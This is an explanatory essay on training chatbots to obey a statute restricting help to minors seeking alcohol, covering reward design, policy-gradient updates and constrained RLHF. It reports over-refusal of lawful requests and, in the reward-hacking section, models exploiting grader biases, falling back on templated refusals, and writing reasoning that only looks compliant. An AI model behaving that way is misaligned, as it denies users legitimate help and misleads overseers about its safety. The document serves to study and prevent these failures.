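Mu and colleagues compared three chatbots, each similar in size to GPT-4, that differed in their safety training. Team members rated the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages a and b, 2ab/(a + b), and falls sharply if either is low.

| Training data | Without forbidden content | Lawful requests not refused | F1 |
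|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 |
| Added human safety comparisons, after the repair | 100% | 84.70% | 91.7 |
| Added rule-based reward | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 |

The rule-based reward struck the best balance between missed refusals and over-refusals, but it was not the safest. F1 weights the two errors equally, while Article 48 penalises only missed refusals. A cautious lawyer could therefore prefer the human data, even though it led the chatbot to refuse about one lawful request in seven. The test was also small, as the raters marked only 70 requests for refusal.

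The difference in safety is clearer in a larger test on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. An automatic check found no forbidden content in 69.34% of the helpfulness-only chatbot's answers, 96.03% of the rule-based chatbot's and 99.82% of the human-data chatbot's. Compared with training for helpfulness alone, the rule-based reward cut the share of answers with forbidden content from about 31% to about 4%.

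The same reward can correct a reward model that is too cautious. Adding it to the reward model trained on human safety data reduced over-refusals by 16%. Adding it to one trained on outdated safety data reduced them by 10% and also made the answers safer.

OpenAI also varied the number of safety prompts used to train a medium-sized chatbot. Adding more made forbidden answers rarer and over-refusals slightly more common, and the style of refusals improved most of all. Changing the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer reduced either forbidden answers or over-refusals but increased the other. The ratio is therefore a policy decision, and a developer should record it as one.

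Refusals to users in distress should be sympathetic and suggest getting help, but at first they were poor. The training mix had about a quarter as many prompts from these users as lawful requests. When the researchers raised the two to roughly equal numbers, the style of the refusals improved and the other safety measures did not get worse. Prompts for Article 48 could need similar attention, since a teenager who is being pressured to drink needs a different refusal from one who is looking for a bargain.

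Leaving out parts of the training method mostly made the chatbot refuse more. Skipping supervised fine-tuning on ideal answers had this effect, as did dropping R_rm on safety-related prompts, though to a smaller extent. Weights chosen by hand also produced more over-refusals than fitted weights. But with hand-chosen weights ten times larger, the chatbot was about as safe as the one trained on human data and refused far fewer lawful requests. A company facing large penalties might reasonably choose that setting.

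On the 518 hand-labelled answers, average accuracy across propositions rose with the grader's size, from 43.78% for the smallest model to 68.05%, 74.84% and then 93.63% for the largest. But the medium-sized grader was only 29% accurate at recognising statements of inability to comply, while a smaller one was 94% accurate. A developer should therefore check each proposition separately with the grader it intends to use.

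Small graders caused the most problems with lawful requests. With the smallest grader, the combined reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one in 32.67% of comparisons for requests the chatbot should answer, compared with 5.18% for those it should firmly refuse. With the largest, the figures were 1.52% and 0.28%. In training, a larger grader left safety about the same but reduced over-refusals, so a company that uses a small grader to save money will probably get a chatbot that is fairly safe but refuses too many lawful requests.

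### Scoring the output instead of the refusal

Rule-Based Rewards still sort most requests into those to answer and those to refuse. This works badly for the question about staying safe at Saturday's party, which the model should answer only in part.

OpenAI changed its approach in 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows why with two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. The o3 model answered the request that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. Its training had made the decision depend on the user's apparent intent, although the information would have been equally dangerous in either answer.

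Their new reward scores the output itself:

r = h × s.

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer can get a high h by doing what the user asked or, where the policy forbids that, by explaining the refusal and offering a useful alternative. The rule-based sum can still give a forbidden answer the highest reward if the ordinary reward model scores it highly enough, but the product gives zero reward to any answer with s = 0, however helpful. The reward scores only the final answer, whereas some other designs score the model's reasoning separately.

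For the request about Saturday's party, with invented scores, a plan with drinks and amounts might get 0.9 × 0 = 0. "I can't discuss alcohol" would get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and an answer with danger signs, advice on when to call an ambulance and a warning against driving would get 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. This ranking matches the specification, and nobody had to label the request as one to refuse.

The design also suits Article 48 because the statute restricts the chatbot's outputs, not the user's questions. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal conduct around "meaningful facilitation", based on whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. This test is close to New York's "facilitate" but narrower, since the statute does not require the help to be meaningful. A developer that used OpenAI's threshold would rely on a reading of the law that a court might reject.

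Partial scores for safety can also reward answers that break the law. OpenAI gives borderline, low-severity violations an s between 0 and 1. Suppose the party answer also suggests sticking to two beers, which raises h to 0.9 and lowers s to 0.8. The product is 0.72, so it scores higher than the answer without the suggestion. That may be acceptable under a company's own policy, but if the lawyers have decided that suggesting an amount breaks the law, the grader should set s to 0.

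Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one to refuse and the other to give safe-completions. Both had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same data. Each version answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT four times, and a reasoning model graded the responses.

Safe-completions improved safety on prompts with unclear intent and left it about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, because the model replaced bare refusals with explanations and alternatives. However, forbidden answers to malicious requests for help with illegal acts became slightly more common. The researchers argue that these extra failures were probably less severe, which is only partly reassuring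 for a company that faces a penalty per violation.

Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, also compared the safe-completion and refusal-trained versions on prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained answers, and judged a third fewer of the safe-completion answers to be clearly unsafe. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. OpenAI used the safe-completion method in GPT-5.

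### Beam and the two-way scoring rule

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes in detail a simpler rule that still penalises both kinds of error. Reflection is an AI company that publishes its models' weights. Its first such release is Beam, which has 501 billion parameters.

Reflection first labelled every training request as harmless or harmful. A judge model then decides whether Beam answered, refused or pivoted, which means helping with a different goal. Only an answer passes on a harmless request, while a refusal or a pivot passes on a harmful one. For example, responding to the question about careless shops with advice on peer pressure would pass because it counts as a pivot.

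The judge also receives context that may be missing from the latest message. In long conversations it receives the earlier turns, and for jailbreaks it receives the undisguised request. A judge for Article 48 would likewise need the age marker.

The two-way rule depends heavily on the labels. Under the similar rule that Reflection uses for testing, an answer that withholds some details still counts as an answer. The same careful advice about Saturday's party would therefore pass if someone had labelled the request harmless and fail if they had labelled it harmful.

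Safety tasks made up 5% of the reinforcement learning for the model that Reflection trained for safety and alignment, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. Reflection left out tasks the model already handled reliably. During this training, the model's score for refusing harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms and its score for answering harmless ones fell by 10.5%. The high proportion of harmful tasks is a plausible cause, given what OpenAI found when it varied the same ratio.

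Reflection then combined this model with one it had trained mainly for coding and reasoning, using distillation, which trains one model to imitate others. This partly reversed the earlier changes in the scores, as refusals of harmful requests fell 4.4% and answers to harmless ones rose 9.9%. After both stages, Beam was slightly better at refusing harmful requests than after supervised fine-tuning, and slightly worse at answering harmless ones. So a developer can't assume that later training will preserve the balance reached in an earlier round.

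Model size affected the two errors differently. In an earlier experiment, Reflection increased the safety model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or method. Over-refusals fell by 48.7% in relative terms, but the score on harmful requests got 3.1% worse. OpenAI's larger graders had also reduced over-refusals without making the chatbot much safer. Greater capability seems to help most in recognising that a suspicious-looking request is harmless, so a company still has to check for missed refusals when it moves to a larger model.

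The released Beam refused or pivoted on 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. The 11.1% failure rate on harmful requests somewhat overstates the danger, because the test counts even a vague, safe answer as a failure, and users were trying to get around the safeguards in about half of the conversations. The judge's verdicts matched the majority of human raters 91.5% of the time.

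### Reward models for legal questions

A reward model trained on legal material might seem better suited to scoring outputs against Article 48 than a general one, and a single model that worked for several states would be convenient. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël et al., 2026) tested whether legal reward models transfer between jurisdictions, though for a different task.

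The dataset started with 100 questions about the criminal law of Victoria, Australia. Each question came with ten passages of legal text, which either included or left out the passage that supports the answer. Four language models answered from the passages, and a judge compared their answers. When the supporting passage was present, the better answer used it faithfully, correctly and completely. When it was missing, the better response abstained by stating that the passages were insufficient. These comparisons gave 1,220 pairs for training and testing reward models.

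Training improved the reward models' accuracy at picking the better answer by up to 25.6 percentage points. Models trained mainly on Victorian law also did better on American tests, including a gain of 16.2 points on questions about housing statutes. Some of the skill of checking an answer against a supplied legal text therefore seems to transfer between jurisdictions.

The test measures whether a model grounds its answers and abstains when it lacks evidence. It doesn't measure whether the model refuses unlawful requests, such as a request to name careless shops, which it should refuse even if it knows the answer. The results therefore don't show that a reward model trained on New York's clause would rank refusals correctly under California's. Rewards for correct legal classification are more relevant, because they require a model to apply a rule to facts.

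A common way of scoring an answer is to add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Each of these is negative or zero, so the sum tends to favour short answers, including refusals such as "I can't help with that". Franzone and colleagues substantially improved their legal reward models by balancing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. A developer training on refusals should do the same, or the reward model may reward answers for being short.

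### How a model learns to exploit the grader's mistakes

Graders make mistakes of two sorts, and they affect training differently. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as

J = r_true + B + ε,

where r_true is the reward the answer deserves, B is the judge's systematic bias and ε is random noise. Noise slows learning but tends to average out over many rollouts. Bias doesn't, so the model can raise its score by increasing B without writing better answers. Researchers call this reward hacking.

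A model can learn to exploit a grader's errors without planning to. Suppose the grader tends to pass any answer that opens with "I can't recommend this". A few rollouts happen to start that way and then describe how to buy beer. These get a high reward, so the update makes such answers more likely in the next batch.

A model can also exploit the reward by refusing needlessly. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts it as reward hacking when a model falls back on short, templated refusals or appears safe at the expense of the task. OpenAI's first chatbot trained on human safety data had learned something similar because its reward model gave refusals of lawful requests nearly the maximum score.

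A developer may find dozens of flaws in a grader and have time to fix only a few. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a way to choose. They estimate how often a flaw will earn a reward in one training step, which they call its exposure:

exposure = N × p × f.

A flaw's exposure is N × p × f, where N is the number of rollouts in a step, p is how often the model produces the faulty pattern before training, and f is how often the grader accepts it. For Article 48, suppose there are 10,000 rollouts per step. If the grader accepts a list of shops disguised as a poem 60% of the time but the model writes one in only 0.01% of rollouts, the exposure is 0.6. A refusal that ends with a helpful hint might get past the grader only 20% of the time but appear in 2% of rollouts, which gives an exposure of 40. The developer should first fix how the grader scores these hints, even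 though it accepts the disguised lists more often.

The researchers tested the idea on models solving maths problems, where judges sometimes accepted junk, such as a single bracket, as a correct answer. A model exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main training runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6.

The evidence may not fully apply to refusals. Lyu and colleagues taught their models the faulty patterns, and models that had not been taught them did not exploit the reward within 300 steps. Exploitation also appeared only on problems that the model rarely solved, where cheating was often the only way to get a reward. On a forbidden request, a model can nearly always get the reward without cheating, by refusing. The risk of exploitation is probably greater for requests that need a careful partial answer.

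*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on safety judges. Before any training, it compared human labels with the output of Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Other safety classifiers missed many of the same answers, so adding a second judge would have helped less than one might expect.

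They then trained two small models against such judges. With the reward 1 − p, where p is Jev's probability of harm, harmful answers became much rarer overall. By their main measure, the number of harmful answers that Jev confidently missed fell in all 11 runs, although the drop was statistically clear in only 7. But these misses usually made up a growing share of the remaining harm. As an invented example, if harmful answers fell from 100 to 20 and confident misses fell from 10 to 6, the share of misses would rise from 10% to 30%.

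The same judge worked worse as a yes-or-no reward. Any answer with p below 0.5 then earned the full reward, and in both runs Jev confidently passed more harmful answers. One likely reason is that the model no longer earned more for replacing a slightly suspicious answer with a clearly harmless one. A developer should probably keep the grader's probabilities in the reward, as OpenAI did, even though a statute lends itself to yes-or-no questions.

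To limit the damage, *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the grading criteria before training starts. It also describes Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random part of the criteria at each step so that the model doesn't train against a fixed list. For Article 48, it would be safer to drop only criteria about style, because a step without the question about practical help would reward the list of shops.

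A developer also has to repeat its checks when the supplier releases a new version of the judge. Lee and colleagues rescored all 4,324 of their test answers with an updated Jev for 14 cents and found almost the same weakness, with 29 confident misses instead of 30. They also recommend a new training run with the updated version, because rescoring a fixed set of answers can't show what a model will learn to exploit. Late in training, two people read a sample of the answers and found 10 harmful ones that Jev had confidently passed. The researchers gave those 10 to other language models, including some of the most capable available, and none caught more than one.

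## The update: how scored answers change the model

After the grader scores a batch of rollouts, the training algorithm calculates how to change each of the model's weights. It uses only the answers and their rewards, and has no access to the statute or the specification.

### From rewards to weights

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

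log π(y|x) = Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Here x is the request, y is the answer, yₜ is the t-th token of the answer, and π is the model's policy, meaning the probabilities it assigns. The gradient, ∇ log π(y|x), lists for each weight which direction of small change would make the answer more likely, and at what rate.

For each request, the algorithm calculates each rollout's advantage, A, by subtracting the rollouts' average reward from that rollout's reward. It then moves the weights along the gradient of each rollout with a positive advantage and against the gradient of each rollout with a negative one, in proportion to the size of A.

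Over many rollouts, these movements average out to the policy gradient,

∇J = E[ A(x, y) × ∇ log π(y|x) ],

where J is the expected reward and E means the average over requests and rollouts. Subtracting the average reward doesn't change the direction of the expected update, but it makes individual updates much less erratic.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model for mathematics, points out that supervised fine-tuning fits the same formula, with a coefficient of 1 for every example. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore make approved answers more likely, but it has no negative examples. Reinforcement learning can also directly make an unwanted answer, such as a list of careless shops, less likely.

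In the simplest version, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a rollout begins "I can't help with that" and then names a shop, its low reward makes both the opening and the shop's name less likely. The algorithm corrects this only through other rollouts, in which the same opening leads to a proper refusal and earns a high reward.

### GRPO, PPO and preference optimisation

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the others for the same request. If the rewards are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

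Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

The older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model to predict the expected reward at each token and uses that prediction in place of the group average. This value model is typically about as large as the chatbot, so dropping it saves a lot of memory and computing. Developers still use PPO, including for legal tasks. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a model to judge whether a case complies with a regulation, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

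Both methods limit how far one batch can move the model. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the rollout. The algorithm maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits. With ε = 0.2, once a token in a good answer has become 20% likelier, making it likelier still earns nothing more from that batch.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a reward model nor new rollouts during training. It uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a reference model. A company could use it with a few thousand pairs that its lawyers have checked. But in the standard setup the pairs come from the model before this training, so they don't contain new mistakes it learns during training.

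### One update on a boundary pair

Suppose a 16-year-old asks "Which shops near me sell beer without checking ID?" and the model writes eight rollouts. Two are refusals, which earn a reward of 1, and six name shops, which earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each refusal therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each list of shops has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

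This request can be paired with a lawful one, such as "What's the penalty for a shop that sells beer without checking ID?" This time the model answers correctly in six rollouts and refuses in two.

| Request | Rollouts | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 2 refusals | 1 | +1.73 |
| Forbidden | 6 lists of shops | 0 | −0.58 |
| Lawful | 6 correct answers | 1 | +0.58 |
| Lawful | 2 refusals | 0 | −1.73 |

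In each group, the rarer outcome gets the advantage with the larger magnitude, and the advantages sum to zero. The update pushes the probability of refusal up for one request and down for the other, with equal strength.

If a single adjustable number set the log-odds of refusing the forbidden request, and the algorithm moved it by half the calculated gradient, the first update would raise the refusal rate from 25% to about 29%. Ten such updates would raise it to about 78%. If the lawful request had its own number, its refusal rate would fall from 25% to about 21% in the first update.

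A real model uses the same weights for both requests, including weights that respond to "beer" and "ID", instead of a separate number for each. Training on the lawful request shifts these weights away from refusal about as much as training on the forbidden one shifts them towards it, so the two changes largely cancel out. Training therefore mainly changes the weights that respond to the difference between the requests, which is that one user wants to find a careless shop and the other wants to know the law.

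If the developer trains only on forbidden requests, no rollout earns a low reward for refusing too much, so nothing offsets the updates that reward refusal. Those updates make refusal somewhat more likely after anything that resembles the training requests, perhaps including the question about the friend who won't wake up. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) mixed harmful requests with ordinary, harmless instruction-following tasks during safety training "to prevent collapse into strict refusals". Boundary pairs should give a more precise correction, because the lawful request shares most of its wording with the forbidden one.

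### The KL penalty

Many developers also penalise the model for moving too far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. They maximise

E[r] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL is the average, over the model's own answers, of log(π/π_ref), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty helps to preserve the quality of the model's language and limits how far it can exploit an inaccurate grader.

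For a fixed reward, this objective has an exact solution, a fact that *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses in its analysis of constrained training. At the optimum, r − β log(π/π_ref) must be equal for all answers. Otherwise, shifting a little probability from an answer with a lower value to one with a higher value would improve the total. Rearranging gives

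π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose the reference model refuses the question about careless shops 25% of the time, and refusals earn 1 point more than answers. The odds of refusal start at 1 to 3, and training to the optimum multiplies them by exp(1/β). With β = 0.5, the multiplier is 7.4 and the model refuses 71% of the time. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the model refuses 99.99% of the time.

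The forbidden answer's probability never reaches zero, because the exponential is always finite. At β = 0.1 the answer appears about once in 7,300 rollouts, which would just miss a company's target of fewer than one in 10,000. The company could meet that target with a β below about 0.097 or a larger reward gap.

The result also depends on how often the reference model refuses. Suppose a jailbreak cuts that rate to 1%. With the same reward gap and β = 0.1, the optimal model refuses 99.6% of the time, so about one answer in 220 breaks the law, even though the training included the jailbreak and the grader scored every answer correctly.

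In practice, developers often set the penalty much lower. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04, and Kim and Kumar used 0.001. These numbers don't translate directly into the formula, because GRPO rescales the rewards and applies the penalty token by token. Some recent recipes for mathematics, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), drop the penalty altogether, so the closed-form solution doesn't describe them. *Reasoning Curriculum* drops it to encourage the model to explore.

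The penalty also does little to prevent over-refusal. The algorithm computes it on answers to the training requests, so if those are all forbidden, the penalty doesn't measure changes in how the model responds to lawful requests.

### Why rare violations are hard to train away

The formula describes the result of unlimited training, but a real run stops long before that, and it can learn only from the rollouts it happens to sample. Suppose the model now names shops in only one rollout out of 1,000. The chance that a group of eight contains at least one violation is

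1 − 0.999⁸ = 0.8%.

In the other 99.2% of groups, the model refuses in every rollout and gets the same reward each time. Each reward then equals the group's mean, so all the advantages are zero and the update doesn't make violations rarer. At the company's target rate of one in 10,000, only 0.08% of groups would contain a violation.

If the grader also awards points for style, the rewards will still vary, but the update will improve the wording of refusals rather than the model's compliance. So a rising average reward at this stage doesn't mean that violations are still falling.

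*Reasoning Curriculum* uses a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. This avoids wasting updates on groups without a signal, but the developer still has to generate the answers in the groups it discards. If one answer in 1,000 violates the restriction, finding 100 useful groups of eight would take about 12,500 groups, or 100,000 answers.

Larger groups help because dividing by the standard deviation gives each violation more weight. A single violation has an advantage of −2.6 in a group of eight and −7.9 in a group of 64, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used, so each one has about three times the effect. Some developers would lose this benefit, since *DRA-GRPO* (2025) describes a version of GRPO that leaves out the division. A group of 64 is also more likely to contain a violation, with a 6.2% chance, but only because it has eight times as many answers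 as a group of eight.

Harder requests are usually a better use of the budget. If testers find a way of asking about careless shops that gets a forbidden answer 10% of the time, 57% of groups of eight answers will contain a violation. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Safe RLHF* once their model had learned to handle most of the safety-related requests in their training set. From the second round of training, they had researchers attack the model and added the kinds of request that succeeded to the set. The developer should also pair the new requests with similar lawful ones, or the model may learn to refuse any unusually worded request.

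Another option is to collect forbidden answers from testing and use them as the rejected answers in DPO, so the model doesn't have to produce the violation again during training. A developer can also change the training objective. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a risk-averse objective that maximises the average reward of the worst fraction of responses instead of all of them. If one response in 1,000 breaks the law, violations make up a tenth of the worst 1%, so they count for far more in this objective. But the algorithm still has to sample violations before it can learn from them.

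### Treating the law as a limit

Instead of adding helpfulness and compliance into one score, Dai and colleagues kept them separate. Their method, Safe RLHF, maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where R is the reward for helpfulness, C is the cost of harm and d is the limit. Crowdworkers ranked the same answers once for helpfulness and once for harm, and the researchers trained a separate model on each set of rankings. This made the labelling more consistent. Workers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they had to give one overall preference.

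The algorithm enforces the limit with a multiplier, λ, which acts as a price on harm. It alternates between updating the model to increase

E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

and updating the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d)),

where η is a step size. For Article 48, suppose C is 1 for a forbidden answer and 0 for any other, the limit is 0.1%, and η is 10. If 2% of the rollouts in a batch break the rule, λ rises by 10 × 0.019 = 0.19. If a later batch contains no violations, λ falls by 0.01 and the model can put more weight on being helpful. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports this pattern in a real run, where the multiplier rose while the cost exceeded the limit and then fell. Loosening the limit made the model more helpful and less harmless.

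The adjustable multiplier spares the developer from guessing the right weight for the rule. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or safety, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable multiplier. Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful answers on their test set fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. That drop can't all be credited to the multiplier, because the researchers also added new attack requests and collected new labels between rounds.

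*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to GRPO. It counts each violation as 1 and everything else as 0, so the limit is a maximum violation rate, which a company's lawyers can understand and choose.

They also found a flaw in the obvious way of combining the two methods. If the algorithm adds up the reward and the penalties and then divides by the standard deviation of the total, raising one multiplier changes the divisor for everything else. Raising the multiplier on drug advice, for example, could alter the balance between helpfulness and the flattery clause. They instead standardise the reward and each penalty separately, before applying the multipliers and adding the results. This kept the system closer to its limits while maintaining or improving performance in a simple grid game, a driving simulation and a mathematics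 task, but they did not test it on refusals.

Very strict limits also make violations too rare to measure reliably in a single batch. Suppose the limit is one in 10,000 and each batch has 1,000 rollouts. A model exactly at the limit would produce no violations in about 90% of batches, and λ would fall each time. A single violation in a batch would put the measured rate at ten times the limit. A developer would have to average over many batches to tell whether the model complies.

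### Why a limit on the average permits single violations

Dai and colleagues initially aimed to keep the cost of every answer to every request at or below zero. They replaced this goal with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the safety of every possible answer.

The change allows very safe answers to offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another +5. The average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of zero, although the second answer is unsafe. Under Article 48, an extremely cautious reply to one teenager would make up for a list of shops sent to another.

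The same thing happened in their tests. The Safe RLHF version of a small chatbot had an average cost of −12.50, far below the limit, but only 90.58% of its answers were individually safe. Peng and colleagues' method replaces C with max(C, 0), so that a safe answer counts as zero however safe it is. This raised the share of safe answers to 96.08% and also made the model more helpful. However, these figures come from the same cost model that guided the training. On another set of requests, GPT-4 rated only 72.03% of the new model's answers as safe, compared with 51.16% for Safe RLHF.

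Scoring every violation as 1 and every other answer as 0 also prevents this kind of compensation, but violations can still be concentrated in one kind of request. If the limit is 0.1% and requests in a particular slang make up 0.1% of the training set, the model can give a forbidden answer to every request in that slang and still meet the limit. Separate limits for different kinds of request would reduce this risk. Girgis and colleagues' method allows several limits, as does the method in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

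An average is also a poor measure of how severe the worst answers are. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. They aim to make the new model no more likely than the reference to exceed any given level of harm, although their algorithm optimises an approximation of this condition. They report answers that are less harmful than Safe RLHF's and similarly helpful. For legal compliance, the choice of reference matters, because a model can improve on a bad reference at every level of harm and still break the law often.

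*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) presents a framework that gives a probabilistic guarantee that a model meets its limit. But the limit applies to the expected cost, so a model can pass with high confidence and still give some forbidden answers.

Even a low average failure rate can be expensive under Article 48. If minors make a million requests a year for forbidden help and the model fails once in 10,000, it gives 100 forbidden answers. Penalties could reach $2.5 million if a court counts each answer as a violation.

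### What legal rules demand beyond physical safety

Researchers originally developed most constrained reinforcement learning for physical safety. A typical rule is that a drone must stay away from an airport, which a program can check from the drone's position alone. In *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, Ashton (2021) argues that legal rules are often more complex in ways that affect the whole training process.

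Whether an act is legal can depend on what came before it. Many laws prohibit causing an outcome, rather than the outcome itself. British financial rules, for instance, forbid a trading algorithm from creating or contributing to a disorderly market, but a market can become disorderly for other reasons. Some offences depend on intent, and others, such as attempt, cover conduct even when the harm never occurs. When many rules apply at once, obeying one may mean breaking another, so the system may need to rank them.

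Ashton concludes that a developer has to solve three problems, usually in this order: describe the law in a form a machine can interpret, determine whether given behaviour breaks it, and constrain the learning. Using a cost function C presupposes that the first two are already solved.

This argument applies well to parts of Article 48. A teenager could ask which shops are nearby, then which have self-checkouts, then which of those never ask for ID. Each answer might look harmless alone, but together they facilitate a purchase. A grader that scores only the last answer would miss this, and Safe RLHF as Dai and colleagues built it handles only single exchanges. Applying the word "facilitate" also requires judging what an answer would foreseeably help the user do.

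The chatbot case is simpler than Ashton's examples in other ways. The drug clause restricts what the chatbot outputs, so the grader doesn't have to decide what the model intended. Ashton was also writing mainly about systems such as trading algorithms, which may need added memory to follow a rule about past events, whereas a chatbot normally receives the earlier conversation as part of its input. His argument therefore applies more to the grader than to the update. GRPO can use a verdict about an entire conversation as easily as one about a single sentence.

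## Training a model to reason from the text of the law

A model that learns only from scored answers never has to read the rule behind the scores, so it may handle only requests that resemble those in its training. Suppose a developer trained a model on dozens of questions about shops that are careless about checking ID, none of which mentioned deliveries. A 16-year-old then asks, "What should I tell the driver if he wants ID for my beer order?" A model that had learned to check whether its answer gives a practical step towards obtaining alcohol could still work out that it should refuse.

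Reasoning models make this approach possible because they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. A developer can train such a model to go through the relevant facts, such as the user's age and location, and apply the rule to them. For this to produce lawful behaviour, the model has to reach the right verdict and then give an answer that follows from it. Research on training with actual statutes has mostly measured whether the verdicts are right.

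### Court decisions as a source of rewards

In *Law Informs Code* (2023), John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, made an early proposal for using law in training. He argued that nobody can specify in advance the right action for every situation an AI system will meet. Legislators have the same problem, and they partly solve it with standards such as "reasonable", which courts apply to situations that nobody foresaw.

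*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) described "reinforcement learning with legal feedback". A developer would convert court opinions into records, each containing a state (the circumstances), an action, and a legal reward (whether the court approved of the action). The records could then supply rewards for training.

Nay tested whether language models could predict these rewards for fiduciary duty, which requires people such as investment advisers to act in someone else's interest. He started with more than 18,000 American court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of this duty, and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 converted these into records and discarded conversions with low confidence. Just over 500 opinions remained, with a median of seven steps each. In one step, a bank left members of its retirement plan in funds that cost more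 than others with identical management, and the legal reward was negative.

Given only the state and the action, text-davinci-003 predicted the reward correctly 78% of the time. Its predecessor scored 73%, and a smaller model from 2020 scored 27%. Always giving the same verdict would have scored about 50%. The smaller model could also answer "unsure", which always counted as wrong in this test, so its score doesn't necessarily mean that it usually gave the opposite of the correct verdict.

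The 78% probably overstates how well the model understood the law. The same model had written the records, and paralegals had not finished checking them. Judges also write their opinions after deciding the case, so the wording can reveal the outcome. One record says the bank added "expensive, poor-performing mutual fund offerings", from which a model could guess that the court disapproved without knowing anything about fiduciary duty.

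Nay did not train a model on these rewards. His proposal is attractive because the judgments would come from a public institution instead of paid raters or the developer. However, Article 48 is too new for courts to have applied it. Later decisions would concern only forbidden answers, since the article doesn't penalise over-refusal. Legal feedback alone would therefore never give a low reward for refusing to help the user whose friend won't wake up.

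### Teaching a model the specification

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method OpenAI developed to teach its o-series reasoning models the text of its safety policies instead of court opinions.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. The researchers give a reasoning model a request together with the relevant policy, and the model reasons from the policy before answering. A judge model that also has the policy scores the results, and the researchers keep the highest-scoring ones, so nobody has to write example reasoning or answers by hand. They then remove the policy from the prompt and train the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. To reproduce the reasoning without the policy in its input, the model has to learn what the policy contains.

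The second stage is reinforcement learning. The judge scores the model's answers using the policy, without access to the chain of thought. Rewarding the chain of thought directly could teach the model to write reasoning that only looks compliant.

The policy for Article 48 would be the five questions about the drug clause and the lawyers' decisions on how to read them. Good reasoning about the delivery question would include the points that the age marker is "minor", that the purchase is unlawful, and that advice on getting past the driver's check is a practical step towards obtaining beer. The training set would also need lawful requests for which the model works through the same rule and concludes that it should answer.

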